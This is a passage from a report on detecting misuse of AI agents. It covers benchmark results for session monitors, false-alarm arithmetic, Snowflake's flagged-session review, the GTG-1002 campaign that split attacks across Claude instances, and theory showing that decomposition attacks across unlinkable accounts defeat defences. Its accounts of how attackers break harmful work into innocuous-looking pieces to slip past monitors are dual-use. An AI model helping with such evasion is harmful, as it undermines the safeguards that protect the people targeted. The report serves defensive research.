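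The best monitor using Gemma 4 was the quote monitor, with a well-timed first flag in 49.5 percent of decomposition attacks. That figure is optimistic because Pramod and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing the results. When they set the threshold in advance, using a separate group of harmless transcripts, it fell to 37.8 percent. With thresholds set in advance, the first flags fell as follows:

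| Monitor | Well timed | Early | Late | Never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quote | 38% | 52% | 2% | 8% |
| Single-message | 33% | 44% | 1% | 22% |
| Action | 21% | 74% | 1% | 4% |
| Intent | 4% | 89% | 1% | 6% |

The ranking by timing is almost the reverse of the ranking by recall. The intent monitor caught the most attacks but had the worst timing. The single-message monitor came second on timing, though it missed the most attacks. Late flags were rare for all four.

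Part of the intent monitor's low score comes from how the window is defined. The window always starts with a message from the agent, but the monitor also scores the user's messages and often flagged the request just before the agent acted on it, which counted as an error. When Pramod and colleagues counted only its scores for the agent's messages, its best result rose from 17 percent to 41 percent. Treating those earlier flags as errors makes little sense for a firewall, because blocking the request would be better than waiting for the agent to begin.

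Many of the other early flags were reasonable too. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 that came more than one message before the window. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive email or looking for someone's login details. Two were on steps that already met the definition of harm, so the label was probably late. Only one was on an ordinary action. This small sample suggests that the monitors often detected where a task was heading before the window opened.

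Whether that is a fault depends on what happens after a flag. Ending the session during preparation may interrupt someone who would never have gone further, but if the session goes to a reviewer instead, an early flag gives the reviewer more time. In the example, a flag at message 14 would have come before any employee received the email, yet the benchmark gives it no credit.

The labels are also uncertain. Claude Opus 5 marked the message where the harm began in each decomposition attack. A model from another company relabelled 40 of these attacks and chose the same message in 27. The labelling rules don't count an unsent draft as harm, and the assistant in the supplier session never sends the message it drafts, so that session might have no harm window.

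Timing was much less of a problem for injections, where nothing harmful happens until the agent reads the planted instruction. The action monitor's first flag was well timed in 95 percent of them.

### When the agent refuses

To test how monitors respond to a refusal, Pramod and colleagues copied 548 harmful transcripts up to a chosen point and had the agent refuse to continue. In one version, the agent refused at *E*, so it never committed to anything harmful. They counted any flag on these copies as a false positive. With Gemma 4, each monitor used the threshold that kept its false positive rate on ordinary harmless transcripts within 10 percent.

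| Monitor | Refused at *E*, still flagged |
|---|---|
| Single-message | 28% |
| Quote | 38% |
| Action | 47% |
| Intent | 95% |

The single-message and action monitors didn't flag the refusals. They had already flagged an earlier message, usually a preparatory step. The intent monitor, however, gave the refusals an average score of 9.3 out of 10. A refusal that mentions fraud repeats the evidence that the user may be planning it, so a monitor looking for malicious intent may count the refusal as further evidence of that intent.

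These flags are false positives only if the monitor's job is to stop the agent from causing harm. The user has the same goal whether or not the agent helps. If the assistant in the supplier session had refused message 5, the company would not have needed a monitor to block the draft. It would still have wanted to know that someone might be using the clerk's password, so the intent monitor would have been right to flag the session.

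However, all the copied transcripts came from attacks, so this part of the benchmark can't measure how often a monitor would flag an honest user after the agent mistakenly refused their request. If the assistant wrongly refused the clerk's message 5, the refusal could make her session look more suspicious.

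## False alarms, separate sessions and the limits of a transcript

Precision falls as misuse becomes rarer, and misuse is probably far rarer in real traffic than in the tests described so far.

### When misuse is rare

Suppose a provider screens 1,000,000 sessions, 100 of them harmful, with a classifier that has 95 percent recall. The classifier catches 95 of the 100. The number of false alarms depends on the false-positive rate among the other 999,900 sessions. The last column assumes that a reviewer spends ten minutes on each flagged session.

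| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | about 100,000 | 0.09% | 16,700 |
| 1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% | 1,680 |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% | 180 |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% | 33 |

The first row uses the same false-alarm limit as the Oxford benchmark. Reviewing the flags in that row would take about nine people a full year, and roughly one flag in a thousand would be real.

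Better recall would hardly improve precision. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, raising recall from 95 to 100 percent would raise precision from 8.7 to 9.1 percent, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01 percent would raise precision to nearly 50 percent. Security researchers have known about this problem since at least 2000, when Stefan Axelsson described it for software that detects intruders in computer networks.

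Such a low false-positive rate is also hard to demonstrate. As a rule of thumb, if a test on *n* harmless sessions produces no false alarms, we can conclude only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 0.1 percent would therefore take about 3,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms. Highflame's test of DeepContext used 800, and the decomposition part of the Oxford benchmark used 583.

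Low false-alarm rates are possible. Anthropic's newest weapons classifiers would have refused only 0.05 percent of real traffic, but payment fraud is a less distinctive subject than weapons. A second classifier could recheck flagged sessions. If both classifiers use the same text, though, both may flag a job that is unusual but legitimate.

### What reviewers found in 610 flagged sessions

Snowflake, a cloud data company, has published rare data from real work. Its detector analyses an AI agent's session as an ordered series of objectives, decisions and actions to identify users who direct the agent towards a cyberattack or other unauthorised goal. Reviewers examined 610 sessions it flagged in the company's internal data.

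| Reviewers' finding | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

The detector flagged about 27 authorised sessions for every confirmed detection. Even if all 28 unresolved sessions were real detections, precision would reach only 8 percent.

This doesn't necessarily make it a bad detector. In the million-session example, 27 false alarms for each true one would mean a false-positive rate of about 0.25 percent, lower than almost any in the earlier comparisons. The review covered only flagged sessions, so we don't know how many harmless sessions the detector passed or how many harmful ones it missed. Its actual false-positive rate could therefore be much higher or lower. Snowflake warns against treating the counts as a measure of accuracy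 in production.

Most of the false alarms came from legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as security reviews, troubleshooting and permission checks. Snowflake found that the model's confidence was a poor substitute for context. If so, raising the confidence threshold might remove real detections along with the false ones. Snowflake now plans to give more prominence to who owns a system, what the user has permission to do, what the user asked for and what effect the actions had. A transcript may contain the request and some of the effects, but ownership and permission usually have to come from company records.

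Snowflake also mentions 98.2 percent accuracy for the fast models it intends to use. Accuracy is a poor measure for rare events, since a tool that never flagged anything in the million-session example would be 99.99 percent accurate.

### A campaign in pieces

Even a perfect session classifier can use evidence from only one session. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that used its coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, designated GTG-1002, and confirms a handful of successful intrusions.

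The group's software split each attack into small technical tasks and assigned them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences. The software kept track of the attack and combined the results from many sessions, so no instance of Claude needed the full plan.

Anthropic says it detected the attack because the activity was sustained, but it does not identify the exact signal. The activity was conspicuous, with thousands of requests at its peak and often several operations per second. Investigators then spent ten days mapping the campaign and banned accounts as they found them.

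The case shows that a capable group can get harmful work done through tasks that seem acceptable one at a time. It is weaker evidence that a session-level classifier would have failed, because some of the work ran for days with its context intact, and a classifier reading one of those long sessions might have recognised the attack. A smaller crime, such as the six-message theft in the supplier session, would also lack the volume that probably helped to expose GTG-1002.

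Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the same pattern in later cases, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons spread its work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the full purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. A user in Russia bought goods for likely defence customers while hiding who would use them. His requests for quotes, tender documents and supplier details were, in Anthropic's words, "individually mundane", much like the messages in the supplier session. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common the pattern is.

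How hard it is to join the pieces depends on how the user separates them. If the thief opened a new chat for each of his six questions, the company could still join them, because they would all come from the clerk's account. If he used passwords stolen from three employees, the company would need another link, such as a shared device or the same supplier's name in each chat. If he wrote the final message with a public chatbot at home, the company would have no record of it.

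Splitting work between providers creates the same gap on a larger scale. Anthropic describes a network of dating apps that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas, while other companies' models edited the photos and suggested replies for paid human workers. The deception wasn't visible in any single exchange with Claude. Anthropic shared its findings with the other companies only after its own investigation.

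### Linking activity by account

Providers therefore also monitor accounts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its current flagship model, lists as one threat a user who combines permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools". Accounts that reach a risk threshold for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons may get a deeper automated review, and some go to a human reviewer. OpenAI can then add monitoring, restrict certain capabilities, invite the user to apply for a verified-access programme, or suspend the account.

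A provider can also restrict a suspicious user without banning them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes training Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. This suits uncertain evidence better than a ban does, because an honest user flagged by mistake loses some help but keeps the account.

Many accounts belong to companies whose applications serve thousands of people, so a ban could cut off all those users because of one person's behaviour. OpenAI lets these companies attach a safety identifier to each request to distinguish their users. If the clerk's employer used one identifier for the whole company, OpenAI would have no direct way to separate her questions from her colleagues'.

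OpenAI runs a separate monitor for agents that exceed their instructions, and it checks certain stateless requests one at a time. These requests carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can't connect them into one sequence or pause the conversation automatically.

An account also doesn't reliably represent one person. Anthropic investigated one account that turned out to be a reseller's relay, with more than a dozen unrelated customers and tens of thousands of messages in a few days. A tool that judged this account as one user would have mixed the customers' purposes together. In another case, a group had nine accounts and used eight only for ordinary freelance work. In a third, criminals used a victim's stolen API key for about three weeks, and their requests would have appeared under the victim's name.

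Bans don't always last. The operator of a platform that gave researchers in unsupported regions access to Claude returned within days of a ban, and later registered subscriptions under new identities. A separate analysis by Anthropic covers 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The total is evidence of active enforcement, but it doesn't measure how many people were behind the accounts, how many came back, or how many others Anthropic never found.

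### When identities cannot be linked

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) works out what a provider can achieve when an attacker has identities that the provider can't connect. Suppose three new accounts each request one piece of a harmful task. One person might control all three and combine the answers, or the accounts might belong to three strangers who never share anything. If the requests, timing and account details are the same in both cases, the provider's records are identical, so any rule that uses only those records must treat both cases alike.

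Sun and colleagues also calculate the resulting trade-off. Suppose a task needs four pieces, and honest users request each piece 100 times for their own reasons. The provider is willing to block 1 percent of these 400 honest requests, or 4. If it can't distinguish the honest requests from the attacker's, the only way to be sure of stopping the attack is to block every request for at least one piece, which would turn away 100 honest users. With a budget of 4, it can do that only 4 percent of the time:

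attack success ≥ 1 − 4/100 = 96%

For a single task, the general formula is 1 − *B*/*D*, where *B* is the average number of honest requests the provider is willing to block and *D* is the number of honest requests for the least popular piece. A more accurate classifier doesn't change the result, because the calculation already assumes that the provider knows exactly what each request is for in technical terms and lacks only the knowledge of who will combine the answers.

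Attackers are easier to detect if honest users mostly return through long-standing accounts, because a new account is then a useful warning sign. But Sun and colleagues show that this advantage disappears when attackers can retry and learn from the requests the provider blocks.

Researchers tested ten defences on 91 software and security tasks, along with 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of those tasks. The defences were allowed to block at most 1 percent of the harmless requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated traffic. All ten either exceeded a limit or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of task the defences hadn't encountered before, at least 99 percent of attacks succeeded on the first attempt, and all succeeded within two.

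Tools that group similar requests without knowing who sent them have this limit too. *TwinGate* (2026), an earlier system with the same lead author, reports large improvements over other defences. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a monitor that looks for clusters of harmful requests across independent conversations and found that decomposition attacks could still often get past it. People may also word their requests similarly because they are doing the same job. A company that grouped every question about changing bank details would put the thief's messages together with those of every clerk whose supplier had changed banks.

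The theory describes a worst case. Sun and colleagues built the honest requests themselves and don't estimate how often real attackers keep their identities separate. Many attackers evidently fail to, since Anthropic linked the accounts behind GTG-1002 in ten days. The value of account monitoring depends heavily on how much a new identity costs and how many mistakes the attacker makes.

### The same transcript with two purposes

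Linking every session to the right account still wouldn't reveal what the user wants. Suppose the clerk and the thief send the same six messages and receive the same replies. A text classifier scores only the transcript, so both sessions get the same score, and any threshold flags either both or neither. A larger model would produce a different score, but it would still be the same for both sessions.

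If one in 1,000 sessions with this transcript comes from a thief, the best estimate from the text is a 0.1 percent chance of fraud. A classifier that gave a higher number for one of these sessions would be overconfident, even if that session happened to be the thief's.

Only some harmful sessions have transcripts that an honest user could also have produced. In the earlier example of 100 harmful sessions in a million, suppose that 60 contain something no honest user would write, while the other 40 have transcripts identical to those of 10,000 honest sessions. A perfect text classifier could catch the 60 without any false alarms, and better classifiers can bring a company closer to that result. But even a perfect one could catch the other 40 only by also flagging the 10,000 honest sessions.

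In biology, the same research can often support either a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic describes a user who had Claude draft a grant application about how a family of viruses evades the immune system. The findings could help someone weaken such a virus or make it more dangerous. Anthropic's classifiers didn't block the request, and the company doesn't claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm. It concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical fields like this one.

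The users may not know the purpose of their work either. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers who mostly believed they were doing basic or defensive work. If one of them had honestly told a chat assistant what the work was for, the assistant would still have been misled.

### Evidence about the user

Evidence from outside the conversation can help distinguish two sessions with identical transcripts. If the supplier session came from a device the clerk had never used, and such devices were 50 times as common in thieves' sessions as in clerks' sessions, the probability of fraud would rise from 0.1 percent to nearly 5 percent. That would justify calling the clerk, who could confirm in a minute whether the session was theirs.

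Verified-user programmes, such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber for security work, collect some of this evidence in advance. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) sets out the principle that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Individual applicants must pass checks that include government identification, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also requires a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small device that proves the user's identity at login. Its help page gives existing members until 1 October 2026 to comply, while Biometric Update gives 1 September as the starting date.

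The programme strongly affects what the model will do. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests for proof-of-concept exploits (small programs that show a security flaw is real) without Daybreak Blue, the access level for verified defenders, and 92 percent with it. For simulated attacks in authorised testing, the share rose from 7.4 to 76.9 percent. The kinds of task are the same in both settings, so most of the difference comes from the user's status. Access still has limits, and Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of requests in a broader test of advanced cyber tasks.

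Access to Astra's full cyber capabilities is even more limited. Fortune (2026) reports that the first testers include the US government and companies in the trusted programme, though OpenAI declined to name the companies. OpenAI plans to extend advanced work to Daybreak Blue users later.

OpenAI has a similar programme for biology, open to life-science organisations that pass checks on the institution and its intended use. OpenAI still monitors these users and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help for everyone. Anthropic argues that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology capabilities. It also has a programme for security work. According to NeuralTrust, it can lift some of Claude Opus 5's blocks for vetted defenders.

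Verification shows who someone is and where they work, but not what they will do with an answer. An employee who passed every check could still attack a former employer. OpenAI requires that members own the systems they test or have explicit permission to test them, but that permission depends on a contract, and a user can falsely claim it in a chat. The OpenAI system card lists stolen accounts and work outside the approved scope as remaining risks among trusted users. A hardware key would probably have stopped the thief, who has only the clerk's password, but it would not stop a dishonest clerk.

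These programmes also shut out some honest people. An independent researcher may have no institution to vouch for her, or may live in a country where OpenAI restricts access. Verification works best for a small number of professionals with unusual needs. It would be impractical for a company to make every clerk apply for special approval before discussing bank details, and anyone in the payments team would qualify anyway.

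### Privacy and retention

To link sessions, a provider has to keep the conversations, or data derived from them, and attach them to a user. People tell chat assistants about illnesses, debts and trouble with their managers. A store of such conversations could leak, and someone could later search it for purposes unrelated to safety.

False alarms add to the intrusion on users. If a person reviews every flagged session, a false-positive rate of 10 percent in the million-session example means that strangers read about 100,000 harmless conversations to find 95 harmful ones. A company can therefore use the false-positive rate to estimate both this intrusion and its reviewers' workload.

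Even a targeted search mostly turns up innocent activity. Anthropic examined 30 days of use associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It withheld the scientists' names in its published biology cases because identifying them could expose them to harm.

Providers need to keep data to reconstruct misuse that is slow or divided. The GTG-1002 investigators could trace the campaign only through records that still existed. If a provider deleted transcripts after 30 days, it would never hold two questions at once from someone who asked one every six weeks. Some customers have zero data retention, meaning the provider doesn't store their prompts and replies. Anthropic found that the platform for researchers in unsupported regions had used such a service to hide what its users were asking.

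Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biology requires information about accounts and institutions, along with some data retention. Its cases support that view, but they come from the company's own investigations, and outsiders can't check how many it would have missed with a shorter retention period. OpenAI also seems to link access to data retention. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* reports that approved users with zero data retention may face extra restrictions on the programme's capabilities.

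Some monitoring is possible without storing conversations. OpenAI checks agents' actions as they happen while keeping its zero-retention commitments, although it can't always explain afterwards why it stopped a conversation. This protects against a harmful action in progress, but it leaves no record to compare with later sessions.

Companies can also reduce what reviewers and models learn about users. Snowflake replaces identities with aliases and removes sensitive data before its detector reads a session. If a final scan still finds sensitive data, the session doesn't go to the model. Authorised reviewers can recover the identity when they need it, and they must record a reason for every decision. Snowflake treats a flag as the start of an investigation and draws no conclusion from it about the person's intent. These measures limit casual snooping, but an investigator trying to learn whether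 the clerk or the thief sent six messages will eventually have to look at the clerk's records.

### Limiting harm without judging intent

Narrow permissions avoid much of this problem because they apply equally to everyone. Snowflake uses its detector alongside these permissions and cites a rule from Meta that the riskiest AI agent designs combine untrusted input, access to private data, and the ability to change something or communicate with outsiders. A company can remove one of the three, for example by letting an agent read customer records but not send email.

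In the supplier session, the assistant could name the person who can approve a payment today without revealing who will be away later in the month. The clerk could still do her work, but the thief couldn't plan around an absence. The payments team could also phone the supplier on a number already in its files before changing any bank details. That check would work even if the thief had spread his questions over six accounts and three providers, because it happens just before the money would move.

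Sun and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory, since their proof does not cover restricted tools or control over how people use answers. But these measures inconvenience honest users, who have to wait for the phone call or ask a colleague for the date. When the answer itself is dangerous, as it can be in biology, a company has no later chance to intervene.
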